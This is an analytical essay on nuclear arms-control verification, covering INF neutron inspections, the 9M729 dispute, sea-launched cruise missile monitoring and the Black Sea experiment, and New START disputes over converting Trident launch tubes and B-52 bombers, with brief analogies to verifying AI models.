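Suppose the SS-25 benchmark at one point is 10 counts a second. With a tolerance of 50 percent, any later result from 5 to 15 passes. If three warheads gave off roughly three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20 would read about 30 and fail. The tolerance could therefore be enough for telling one warhead from three, though it would be far too loose for measuring a warhead. It also left room for small differences between missiles or in the position of the detector.

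A mismatch obliged the host to open the canister but did not amount to an accusation. If the canister held an SS-25, the issue was resolved. A false alarm therefore revealed a little more of the host's missile, which gave the host a reason to present the canisters properly.

Neutrons were only indirect evidence of the missile type. An SS-20 carrying one warhead instead of three might have produced readings close enough to pass. Opening one chosen canister helped inspectors catch such a disguise. At a base with nine missiles, they would have had a one in nine chance of finding a single disguised SS-20 on each visit, and a one in three chance if there were three. Those odds are not high for one inspection, but a country hiding enough missiles to matter would have had to take the risk repeatedly.

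Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. Once the inspection team named a site, the host had nine hours to get the team there. The team, of up to ten people, then had 24 hours to inspect the site, which the host could agree to extend by eight. No vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile could leave the site until inspectors had checked it. Both countries used all 60 inspections they were allowed in the first three years.

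### What the neutron check depended on

The check worked because the number of warheads left a physical trace outside the canister, and the owner could not easily remove that trace while keeping the warheads. Inspectors know of no comparable trace in the weights of an AI model. The missile trace was also coarse enough that the Soviet Union could accept revealing it. The Soviets had to provide a detailed neutron map of each missile for the benchmark measurements, but later inspections needed only a few readings.

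Interpreting the readings required a baseline that both governments accepted. Both signed the benchmark results and kept copies, so they could not easily argue later about what readings an SS-25 should produce. The Soviet Union also had the right to buy one of the American detectors, study it for 30 days and then decide whether to allow its use. Getting this consent took time, but it made it harder for the Soviet Union to blame an unwelcome result on faulty equipment.

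The number of sites to inspect was also manageable. Richter gives 133 Soviet sites and 34 American ones. Twenty inspections a year would cover about one in seven of the Soviet sites, and only the former SS-20 bases among them mattered for the neutron check.

Short-notice inspections were also limited to current and former sites on the treaty's list, so an SS-25 base that had never held banned missiles could not be inspected this way. For such bases, each side could ask the other up to six times a year to open the shelter roofs and display the missiles for satellites. Satellite images could show the number of canisters but not their contents. The right to make these requests lasted no more than three years.

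The treaty had no end date, but the rights to inspect bases and monitor factories expired in 2001, after 13 years. Each side then depended mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence again.

### The range of the 9M729

The later dispute was about whether a Russian missile could fly 500 kilometres or more, which would put it under the treaty's ban. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations, already had a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M728, and gave its range as 490 kilometres. It then developed a similar one, the 9M729, which became the subject of the dispute.

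Like SALT II, the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before its fuel ran out. It also made an exception that let a country test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from launchers for ground-based missiles.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, explains how Russia used this exception. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. A long flight from a fixed launcher could be legal if the missile was meant for a ship, and a short flight from a mobile launcher was legal for a short-range missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. Coats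 said that Russia had completed the tests by 2015 and had fielded several battalions of the missiles by late 2018.

Russia denied this throughout. Coats said Russia acknowledged the missile's existence only after Washington published its name, and then maintained that its range was legal. On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed the launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign attachés, though American officials reportedly stayed away. A general said the 9M729 had a heavier warhead and a new guidance system, and that the extra weight had cut its range to 480 kilometres, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* and a second TASS report.

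According to *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), the cutaway diagram in the Russian presentation showed a missile 0.53 metres longer than the 9M728 but with a virtually identical fuel tank and engine. If the diagram was accurate, the two missiles probably had similar ranges. But Russia also supplied the 490-kilometre figure for the older missile, and a container and a diagram could not confirm either number. To check the ranges, inspectors would have needed to measure the fuel and know how fast the engine burned it. A neutron detector would not have helped, because the dispute was not about warheads.

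The American case rested on flights that the United States said it had observed, but it did not publish the data, so outsiders had to trust American intelligence about the distances. Coats said, however, that the United States had given Russia detailed information about the flights from the fixed launcher and that Russia refused to answer questions about them. That refusal weakens Russia's denial more than the January display strengthens it, because Russia could simply have said that the flights were legal tests of a missile for ships or aircraft.

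### Launchers in Romania and Poland

Russia's main complaint concerned Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence system in Romania and under construction in Poland. Its launchers held SM-3 interceptors, which the treaty permitted. But the launchers closely resembled those on American warships, which could also fire cruise missiles, and Russia argued that they could hold banned missiles on land. American officials replied that the land version lacked the software and supporting equipment to fire cruise missiles. Coats called Russia's counter-accusations false.

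The treaty's type rule covered launchers that had held or fired ground-launched missiles. Firing a cruise missile from a ship did not clearly bring the launcher under that rule, so the American position had some basis in the wording. But Russia worried about what the launcher could be converted to do, and the wording did little to address that.

Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, proposed a way to resolve both disputes in the Moscow Times article *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*. Russia would show the 9M729 to American experts under agreed procedures, with attention to the size of its fuel tanks. The United States would open some of its launchers to Russian experts, repeatedly if necessary. Examining the missile might have produced useful evidence about its range. Inspecting the launchers would have shown only what they held that day, so the value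 of an inspection would have depended on how quickly a crew could load something else.

The treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016 without progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and met again in December 2017. The United States then warned it would suspend its obligations unless Russia complied by 2 February 2019. On that date it gave the six months' notice the treaty required, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

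## Nuclear and conventional cruise missiles at sea

The INF Treaty did not cover cruise missiles on ships and submarines. For most of the START negotiations, the Soviet Union sought a limit on nuclear-armed ones. The United States refused, and the treaty the two governments signed in July 1991 did not limit them.

The US Navy bought one nuclear and three conventional versions of its Tomahawk cruise missile. The four looked alike and differed mainly in the nose, which held the warhead and guidance system. Each missile reached its ship sealed in a canister or capsule. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) gives figures from before the 1991 Gulf War: 975 conventional Tomahawks for attacking land targets and 527 for attacking ships. The Navy planned to deploy fewer than 880 nuclear Tomahawks and to equip 99 surface ships and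 about 90 submarines to fire any version.

Nearly all of the Soviet navy's cruise missiles had ranges below 600 kilometres and were meant for attacking ships, and most could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The only long-range one, the SS-N-21, was nuclear, so only the United States had a long-range conventional missile to protect. Many analysts thought the greatest drawback of limiting nuclear missiles was that the limits might also restrict conventional ones.

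According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, American negotiators justified their refusal by saying that the missiles were not strategic weapons and that limits on them were "inherently unverifiable". The Navy also had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, which made visits to foreign ports easier. It feared that inspectors would learn how its submarines kept quiet and where its ships were vulnerable.

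### From the factory to the launch tube

OTA's main case was a hypothetical treaty that banned nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles and permitted conventional ones. OTA examined a missile's path from the factory to the ship to identify what a monitor could observe and how a cheater could avoid detection.

Overhead imagery revealed little about cruise missile production. The missiles are small, their factories can look like any other light industry, and airframes for nuclear and conventional missiles look the same from the outside. Inspectors could monitor declared factories, but a country could cheat by building airframes elsewhere or modifying conventional ones. It could get engines and guidance systems from air-launched cruise missiles, whose production START did not restrict.

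Only a few sites fitted nuclear warheads to the missiles, so monitoring those sites looked more promising. But a state could take warheads made for air-launched missiles and attach them at a military base or a civilian factory, if it accepted looser control of the weapons and perhaps a greater risk of accidents. Monitoring the declared sites would also have had a drawback for the United States, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to the weapons-handling areas where the US Navy fitted its warheads.

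A country could store finished missiles at undeclared bases, industrial sites or even the plants that made conventional missiles. A treaty might allow inspectors to visit suspect sites, but they would need at least several hours to arrive, and the host could invent a mechanical problem with their transport. Both sides would probably also want some right to refuse a visit. OTA thought inspectors would have only a small chance of finding illegal missiles this way, though some analysts thought the inspections might still deter cheating.

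Flight tests had helped to settle which ballistic missiles carried several warheads, but they were much less useful for telling nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. A country could test most of what a nuclear missile needed by legally testing a conventional one. A country that wanted to cheat could also run engines indoors and fly missiles around a closed circuit when no satellite was overhead. It could withhold the telemetry too, since existing treaties allowed this for cruise missiles.

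Crews needed only a crane to load the missiles and could do it at a pier, from a tender or in a foreign port. On a submarine, it would probably look just like loading torpedoes. Inspectors on board could check what a ship carried that day, but a state could keep its illegal missiles ashore and load them onto any ships in port within hours. Ships at sea might take days or weeks to return to port to load them.

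At Votkinsk, American inspectors could watch a plant that the Soviet Union could not easily bypass. OTA called this kind of site a choke point and found none for sea-launched cruise missiles. It concluded that monitoring could not detect hidden stockpiles or small covert deployments, and that the United States would have great difficulty detecting preparations for illegal loading. Monitoring could still force a cheater to work at secret sites, adding cost and risk, and could track day-to-day deployments, though perhaps only with inspections on board.

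An alternative was to count ships, which satellites could see. A treaty might attribute a fixed number of nuclear missiles to every ship of a class, regardless of how many each actually carried. But if a destroyer with 61 launch cells was counted as having five nuclear missiles, it could have up to 56 more by giving up its other weapons. Limiting the launch cells would reduce that potential, but the same cells held the missiles that defended the ship against aircraft. OTA judged that a limit low enough to matter would interfere with those defences.

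### Missiles designed for conversion

American conventional Tomahawks needed factory work before they could carry nuclear warheads, but OTA worried about future missiles that crews could convert at sea. A designer could make the whole warhead section exchangeable, so that a crew could swap a conventional one for a nuclear one. Or the conventional warhead could have room for an "insertable nuclear component", a small device that would turn it into a nuclear warhead.

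The insertable component was the harder problem for inspectors. A crew could hide it almost anywhere on a ship and shield its radiation, so even a thorough search might miss it. According to unclassified reports, neither superpower's long-range missiles had either feature. If a state deployed such missiles, inspectors might detect the design by X-raying a random sample, because the space or fittings for a nuclear component could be visible even when the component was elsewhere.

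OTA proposed a modest research programme to determine whether anyone could design a conventional missile that was hard to convert to nuclear use, and whose resistance to conversion inspectors could confirm. This aim resembles the later search for tamper-resistant AI models. If the design worked, a conventional missile on a ship would stay conventional until it returned to a factory, so an inspection would remain informative for longer. But a state could still build nuclear missiles separately and hide them, so OTA called a ban on convertible designs probably necessary but "far from sufficient".

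### The case for inspections

Some scientists outside government thought that officials exaggerated the difficulty of verification. Lewis, Ride and Townsend (1989), in *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, argued that producing and deploying the missiles covertly would not be so easy, and described how a total ban on the nuclear version might be verified.

Parmentola (1990) showed in *Using Shipboard Inspections to Monitor Limits on SLCMs* that American ships had few places to hide a Tomahawk. Frigates, destroyers, cruisers and battleships had no lift large enough to bring one up from the lower decks. The decks were only 10 to 12 feet apart, so a crew could not stand a missile upright and pass it through a hatch. Inspectors would need to check only a few vertical shafts and large compartments on these ships. Even if a destroyer's crew hid a missile, the crane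 in the ship's launch system was too weak to load it. An aircraft carrier had more than 4,000 compartments, but probably only about 200 could hold a cruise missile, and carriers had no standard cruise missile launchers.

Parmentola's argument is strong for missiles on board in peacetime, which OTA also thought inspectors could monitor. Missiles held ashore were a harder problem because ship inspections could not find them.

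Tags and seals could make the shipboard inspections easier. Inspectors would examine each conventional missile at a special site on land, then attach a tag that nobody could copy and a seal that would show tampering. Later they would only have to read the tag and check the seal. Any missile without a valid tag would be illegal, but even perfect tags would identify only the missiles that inspectors saw. According to OTA, only one tag, a paint containing reflective particles, was fully developed and had been tested by people trying to defeat it. Seals for missile canisters were still at an early stage.

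Opinion inside the US Navy varied. A writer in the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Review* called airtight verification "virtually impossible of achievement". But Myers (1989), a Navy lieutenant, concluded in his thesis *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* that technology was not the barrier. He wrote that whether an agreement was verifiable enough was a political decision, and that the Navy would do better to argue that it needed the missile.

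### The warhead on the Slava

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to experiment with ways of verifying limits on these missiles, but no official experiment followed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences organised their own. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta with a nuclear-armed SS-N-12 missile in one of its 16 launch tubes. The navy had removed the other missiles. Scientists from the two countries tried to detect the warhead with seven types of instrument.

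The American team placed a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Such a detector measures the energy of each gamma ray precisely enough to identify the material that emitted it. The Soviets allowed ten minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce the limit. The American organiser recalled that the team collected about 24 minutes of data by adding set-up and calibration periods (Cochran 2011, *The Black Sea Experiment*).

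The detector recorded 393 gamma rays a second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The gamma-ray energies showed that the loaded tube contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of nuclear weapons. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, calculated that the instrument could have identified these materials through the tube from four or five metres away. Counting gamma rays without measuring their energies would have been less reliable, because natural radiation varied by about a factor of two between parts of the ship.

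Soviet helicopters detected the warhead from farther away by measuring neutrons from its plutonium. Their operators divided the ship into ten zones, and the zone with the missile stood out on both passes. At about 30 metres, that zone gave 6.9 neutron counts a second above background, against a detection threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres, it gave 2.9, only just above the threshold of 2.7. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) reported these results in a paper also called *The Black Sea Experiment*. They wrote that the Soviet navy had used the system to find nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, which would mean that the US Navy's silence about its weapons concealed less than the Navy thought.

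Other instruments did worse. A large detector on a vessel alongside could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radiation of the cruiser's steel, and another on shore was too far away.

The conditions also favoured detection. The launcher was above deck and unshielded, as Fetter and von Hippel (1990) noted in another account, *The Black Sea Experiment*, and nobody had tried to hide the warhead. Scientists from both countries agreed afterwards that shielding or a nearby reactor could make a warhead nearly impossible to detect with these methods. Thick tungsten inside the launch tube would have hidden this one from the germanium detector, though inspectors could have found the tungsten by looking inside the tube or passing gamma rays through it.

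The American team found that many different warhead designs fitted its detector readings and concluded that the measurement revealed no sensitive details, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Cochran was told that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had compared the data with known American designs and worked out the warhead's general type. He thought this harmless to Soviet security, but a government deciding whether to allow such a detector would have to consider what an expert could learn by comparing its readings with known designs.

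### Declarations and withdrawals

The two governments settled for declarations outside START. Every year, each side would declare the maximum number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. Neither would deploy more than 880. The ceiling applied only to missiles on ships and submarines, so either side could keep any number ashore. It was also higher than any American plan, so it required no reductions.

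Both governments called the declarations "politically binding", which meant that neither side could enforce them under international law. If one side broke its promise, the other could object and respond politically, but it could not claim that the breach was illegal. No legal rules governed compliance, changes or withdrawal. The declarations did not provide for inspections, although both governments promised to keep looking for effective ways to verify limits. The two governments dealt with the Backfire bomber in the same way. The Soviet Union renewed its 1979 assurance about the aircraft's range and declared that it would keep no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy.

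The ceiling of 880 soon had little practical effect. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered all tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines, including the nuclear Tomahawks. Gorbachev announced a similar withdrawal on 5 October. Both governments now expected to declare zero deployed missiles. They did not have to destroy the missiles they withdrew, and they gained no right to inspect each other's ships or stores.

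Less than two years earlier, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had rejected a proposal to store such weapons ashore. He wrote to Cochran that reloading them in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal, and that there was no effective way to verify an agreement. By September 1991 the political situation had improved, though verification methods were not much better. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August, American officials worried more about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons than about a secret Soviet attack.

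A hidden violation would also have mattered less because each side still had several thousand strategic nuclear weapons. OTA thought that even a few hundred secret cruise missiles might not be alarming. Some analysts feared that a few tens of missiles could attack American command centres without warning. But a cruise missile launched 500 miles away would take about an hour to arrive, and the attack would need almost perfect surprise. OTA concluded that no plausible monitoring could reliably find such a small force, so the remedy was a better warning system. It added that deep cuts in other nuclear weapons would make hidden cruise missiles more important and would probably require a formal agreement on cruise missiles.

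### A new American missile

The Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire the nuclear Tomahawk, and the first Trump administration proposed a successor, the SLCM-N, in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, but Congress revived it in the defence act for fiscal 2024, according to *存在核攻击误判风险，美海军核巡航导弹项目争议不断* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. Critics of the new missile warn that nuclear and conventional cruise missiles are hard to tell apart, so an adversary could mistake one for the other.

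In October 2026, the Navy chose companies to work on prototypes of the missile (Naval Today, *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes*, 2026). In November, *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile* (Naval News, 2026) reported that Raytheon had a contract to develop the design further. The Navy plans to put the missile on Virginia-class attack submarines, among other vessels (Satam, *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile*, 2026). That would reverse part of the 1991 withdrawal, but it would not break a treaty, because Bush's order was unilateral.

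The missile may never be deployed on a submarine. Mauroni (2026) writes in *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile* that Congress has kept the programme going with money that neither the Biden nor the second Trump administration requested. He expects the Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, to cancel it.

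## Converted bombers and submarine launch tubes under START and New START

START relied on political promises to limit sea-launched cruise missiles, but it set binding rules for removing a bomber, silo or submarine launch tube from the count. The owner could either eliminate the weapon by destroying it or convert it to a role the treaty did not limit. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, kept both options and made them much cheaper. The United States then converted 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers by methods whose results Russia said it could not confirm, and the two governments never settled the dispute.

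### Elimination and conversion under START

START limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, and gave both sides seven years to meet these limits. The US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (1996) sets out the elimination rules. An owner had to blow up a silo to a depth of at least six metres or dig it out to eight, then leave the hole visible to satellites for 90 days. To eliminate a bomber, workers cut off the tail, removed the wings and cut the fuselage in two. They had to cut the fuselage where there was obviously no assembly joint, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together.

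START stopped counting a submarine's missiles only after the shipyard removed the whole missile section, or cut out every launch tube along with the hull around it. The treaty had no procedure for converting the tubes to a non-nuclear role. When the US Navy rebuilt four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, it left their missile compartments in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), each submarine therefore still counted as 24 ballistic missiles with eight warheads apiece, so the four together counted as 768 warheads that they no longer carried. A hundred empty American silos also still counted because the Air Force had not destroyed them.

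A country could remove a bomber from the nuclear count by converting it instead of scrapping it. It had to modify the weapons bays so that they could not carry nuclear weapons, and remove or modify the joints that held such weapons outside the aircraft. The converted bomber then had to stand at a viewing site before it could fly again, and the other side had 20 days to inspect it there. The bomber changed category when the inspection ended or the 20 days passed.

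The protocol did not specify how permanent these modifications had to be, but other rules partly made up for that. Article V of the *START Treaty* (US State Department) barred both sides from turning conventional bombers back into nuclear ones, so even one reconverted aircraft would have been a violation. Nuclear and conventional bombers could not share a base, and nuclear weapons for bombers had to be stored at least 100 kilometres from any conventional bomber base. A state that wanted to rearm its conventional bombers would therefore have had to refit the bays and also move either the aircraft or the weapons, and satellites had some chance of detecting that movement.

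### Taking warheads off missiles

START attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied that by the number deployed, rather than counting warheads one by one. For a new type, the attributed number was based initially on the most reentry vehicles (the cones that protect warheads on the way down) that its owner had tested on it. If the missile performed the maneuvers for releasing a reentry vehicle during a test but released nothing, that counted too. START thus defined a disguised test, which American officials had avoided doing in the 1970s.

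START also dealt with the gap that Carter had pointed out to Gromyko, in which a state tests a missile with one warhead and later gives it several. For most new types, the attributed number could not be lower than the largest whole number below this result:

0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested

Throw-weight is roughly the payload a missile can deliver. Suppose a new missile had a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its owner had tested it with a single reentry vehicle weighing 150 kilograms. The formula gives 5.3, so the missile would count as carrying at least five warheads. A designer who wanted a large missile to count as carrying only one warhead would have needed to give it a heavy warhead or a smaller payload.

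START let countries remove warheads from existing missiles and declare a lower number for them, which was known as downloading. The treaty limited this because a crew might later put the warheads back. Each side could remove at most 1,250 warheads from its count. The United States could download its Minuteman III and up to two other types, with at most four warheads removed from each missile of those other types. Heavy missiles such as the SS-18, which had the most room for warheads, could not be downloaded. Missiles of the same type with different declared numbers of warheads could not share a land base, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart there. Once a country had lowered a number, it could not raise it again.

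The most demanding rule concerned the reentry vehicle platform, the structure at the top of the missile that holds the warheads. Removing two of three warheads leaves two empty places on the platform. START required the owner to destroy the platform of every downloaded Minuteman III and fit a new one. For other types, this requirement applied only if the owner removed more than two warheads, so a missile cut from eight warheads to six could keep its old platform.

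A new platform meant that restoring the warheads would take hardware the owner was not supposed to have, and building several hundred platforms would take time. Downloading was still reversible, because a factory could build the old design again.

START II, the 1993 treaty that never entered into force, dropped this requirement. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, by the Moscow-based Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, attributes the change to American insistence. The centre expected the United States to defend the change as a way to save money. It wanted the next treaty to restore the requirement, to prevent a rapid increase in warheads on the American Minuteman III and Trident II missiles and the Russian SS-19.

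New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile. Each country could change the number at any time, as long as its total stayed within 1,550, and inspectors could check one missile at a time, chosen at random. This gave a more accurate picture of the deployed force than START had, but empty places on missiles didn't count toward the limit. Kristensen (2018) reported in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* that 212 American submarine missiles carried 945 warheads in September 2017. At eight warheads each, they could have carried 1,696, so the Navy had room for about 750 more without reopening any converted launch tubes.

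### The B-1B complaint

Russian specialists were already unhappy about bombers in the 1990s. The Moscow centre complained mainly about the B-1B, an American bomber that had moved to conventional missions. The centre wrote that 93 of these aircraft still had the guidance equipment and attachment joints for nuclear weapons, and estimated that B-1Bs alone could add more than 2,000 weapons to the American force.

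Neither side seems to have disputed the physical facts. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the United States had stopped equipping the B-1B with nuclear weapons but had never put it through START's conversion procedures. Every B-1B therefore still counted under START as a nuclear bomber with one warhead, so the United States was not claiming credit for a conversion it had not carried out. Russia had a stronger complaint about the size of the bombers' nuclear potential, because one warhead was a very low figure for an aircraft of that size.

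Under New START, the United States wanted to exclude all B-1B bombers from the count. It agreed to show Russia a converted aircraft in the treaty's first year and to give every converted B-1B a distinguishing feature, to be listed in the treaty database. Once the whole fleet had that feature, none of the bombers would count.

### What New START asked of a converted weapon

New START set limits of 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. An empty launch tube therefore counted toward the limit of 800 until its owner eliminated or converted it.

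*New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains that elimination made a weapon inoperable, while conversion had to make a launcher or bomber incapable of its nuclear role, using procedures whose results the other party could confirm. The analysis says the parties had "considerable flexibility" in how they did this.

The flexibility was deliberate. Both governments wanted cheaper procedures than START's, and Russian negotiators had reportedly complained about the cost of the old ones. The Congressional Research Service adds that by 2010 the parties cared less about closing off every possible method of evasion than about keeping up cooperation. For submarines, the new rules made the largest difference:

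| Route out of the count | What the owner does to the launch tube | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination under START | Removes the missile section, or cuts out all the tubes and the hull around them | A new missile section or a rebuilt hull |
| Elimination under New START | Removes all the hatches, their outer fairings and any gas generators | New hatches, fairings and gas generators |
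| Conversion by size under New START | Makes the tube too short or too narrow for the owner's smallest submarine missile | Clearing or rebuilding the tube |
| Conversion by removing parts under New START | Takes out equipment needed for a launch, such as the gas generator | Replacement parts |
| Conversion by the owner's own method under New START | Anything that leaves the tube unable to launch a missile | Depends on the method |

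New START allowed a submarine launch tube to be converted either by removing its gas generator, which produces the pressure that pushes the missile out, or by filling the tube with concrete. A tube without a gas generator cannot launch a Trident, but a missile would still fit inside. Concrete would take up that space, and clearing it out would be a much bigger job than reinstalling a gas generator. Even New START's elimination rule left the tubes in the submarine, whereas under START a submarine that stayed in service could have no vertical tube wide enough for the owner's smallest ballistic missile.

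The treaty gave the other side several chances to check a conversion. The owner had to give at least 30 days' notice, exhibit the first converted item of each type, and make each converted submarine or bomber available for inspection for 30 days. If the owner developed its own conversion method and the other side had questions, the owner had to demonstrate the method through the treaty's joint commission. But the owner could keep using the method in the meantime, and the other side could not reject it.

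Submarines also undergo major work in shipyards, which neither START nor New START allowed inspectors to enter. The parties did not think they could protect sensitive equipment during a shipyard inspection, so they listed submarines under repair as being at their home bases. They relied on satellites during repairs, and inspectors saw a converted submarine only after it returned to a submarine base.

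### The Trident tubes and the B-52s

The US Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all. Workers removed the gas generators and bolted the tube covers shut. The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers between September 2015 and early 2017, according to Kristensen.

On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, Russia notified the United States that it "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of their nuclear roles (quoted in Scappatura and Tanter). Russia's complaint was that a crew could put missiles back in the tubes, not that the United States was secretly keeping them there.

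The United States relied on these conversions to stay under the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. Kristensen's figures give 280 remaining launch tubes, about 450 silos and 66 nuclear bombers, for a total of 796. Counting the 56 converted tubes and 41 converted bombers would have raised the total to 893, and the United States would have had to destroy or disable more than 90 other launchers or bombers.

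American officials replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible. They said Russian inspectors could return to check that the tubes were still disabled as long as the treaty was in force. Such visits had a precedent. Russia could reinspect the four submarines that now carried conventional cruise missiles a total of six times during the life of the treaty, but no more than twice each.

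Russia based its case on the requirement that the other party be able to confirm the result. An inspector who sees a bolted cover and an empty space where the gas generator was can confirm that the tube cannot launch a missile at the time of the inspection. But if the Navy can refit the parts, the tube is much like an empty launcher, and New START counted empty launchers. The right to confirm would also mean little if the owner could proceed after the other side said it could not confirm the result.

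The detailed rules for launch tubes considerably weaken Russia's otherwise persuasive argument. They allowed a party to use any of the listed procedures, including removing launch equipment, so the United States was free to choose that method over concrete. Russia had accepted this list even though it included reversible methods. Its objection still has some force, because the conversion had to produce a result that Russia could confirm, and the treaty did not settle what would happen if Russia said it could not. In 2017 the two governments reportedly considered a joint statement that they agreed to disagree, but no statement resulted.

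The B-52s were harder to judge than the tubes. A B-52's nuclear capability depends partly on electronic equipment that the crew uses to communicate with the weapon and arm it. Scappatura and Tanter think the Russian statement referred to the lack of any agreed way to check how certain equipment in the weapons bay functioned. Inspectors could see which parts were gone, but could learn little from this about how long it would take to put them back. The missing antennas on the rear fuselage made a converted B-52 easy to recognise, which satisfied the treaty's requirement that it be distinguishable, but they did not make it hard to reconvert.

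Mark Gunzinger, an American specialist and former B-52 pilot, later more or less agreed with the Russian suspicion, describing the conversion of part of the fleet as "a hedge against future uncertainty". New START allowed such a hedge, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the aircraft had left the nuclear force for good.

Russia also raised a smaller objection, about four American silos that START had counted as training launchers. The United States stopped counting them under New START without converting them. It relied on a change of definition, arguing that the silos were not launchers because nobody intended or used them to launch a missile. A visit to one of the silos would probably have shown whether it could launch anything.

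In March 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said Russia would discuss extending the treaty only if the United States responded to the conversion dispute. But in February 2021 Russia agreed to a five-year extension with the tubes and bombers unchanged. Russia evidently valued the limits more than it feared the 97 converted tubes and bombers. That makes military sense, because reopening the 56 tubes, with eight warheads each, would have added 448 warheads, fewer than the U.S. Navy could have added by filling the empty places on missiles it already had at sea or in port.

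### A third standard, from chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 normally requires states to destroy factories that made chemical weapons, but a state with a compelling need can ask permission to convert one to civilian production. Under Article V, the converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant that does not use the most tightly restricted chemicals. The convention's Verification Annex gives inspectors unimpeded access to the plant for ten years after the conversion is certified as complete.

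The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves open the possibility that a determined state could build weapons in an ordinary chemical plant. It requires only that a former weapons plant give its owner no head start. This means comparing the effort of restoring the plant's old role with the effort of starting somewhere else, whereas the test under New START was whether a weapon could currently perform its old role.

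The converted B-52s would surely have failed the convention's standard. The appropriate comparison would be a large aircraft that had never carried nuclear weapons. To carry them, it would need new wiring, new attachments and a long testing programme, whereas a converted B-52 needed only parts that its designers had already fitted once. The Trident tubes would have failed too, because most submarines have no tube that could hold a Trident missile. To pass, the Navy would probably have had to do something close to what START had required, at a similar cost.

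The standard also depends on having something sensible to compare against. Civilian chemical plants are common, and engineers can judge how long it would take to convert one. Few aircraft are comparable to heavy bombers, and the two governments could have argued for years about which one to use. Still, arguing about months of work and missing components might have been more productive than arguing about the meaning of "incapable".

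### After the inspections stopped

The American reply to Russia relied on continuing inspections, which proved less durable than the conversions. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine. From 2020 on, Russia had the right under the treaty to check the tubes and bombers but had no inspectors on American bases to do it.

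Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Donald Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." Even if accepted, the offer would not have brought back inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which ended the obligation not to reverse the weapons conversions.

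In section 1626 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Joe Biden signed in December 2024, Congress authorised the secretary of the Air Force to reconvert the B-52s once the treaty was no longer in force. If the secretary used that authority, the work had to start within 30 days of the treaty's end, which meant by early March 2026, and finish by the end of 2029. Scappatura and Tanter read the law as leaving the decision to the administration. General Thomas Bussiere, who then led the command that runs the bombers, said in June 2025 that his command was ready to carry out such an order.

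Of the 41 converted aircraft, 30 were in the active fleet, ten were in long-term storage in Arizona, and one had been lost in an accident. Reconverting the active ones would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76. The Air Force estimated that this would cost about $150,000 an aircraft. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so that is about $7,500 for each missile added to the fleet's capacity. Reconverting the stored aircraft would presumably cost far more, because they would first have to be made airworthy.

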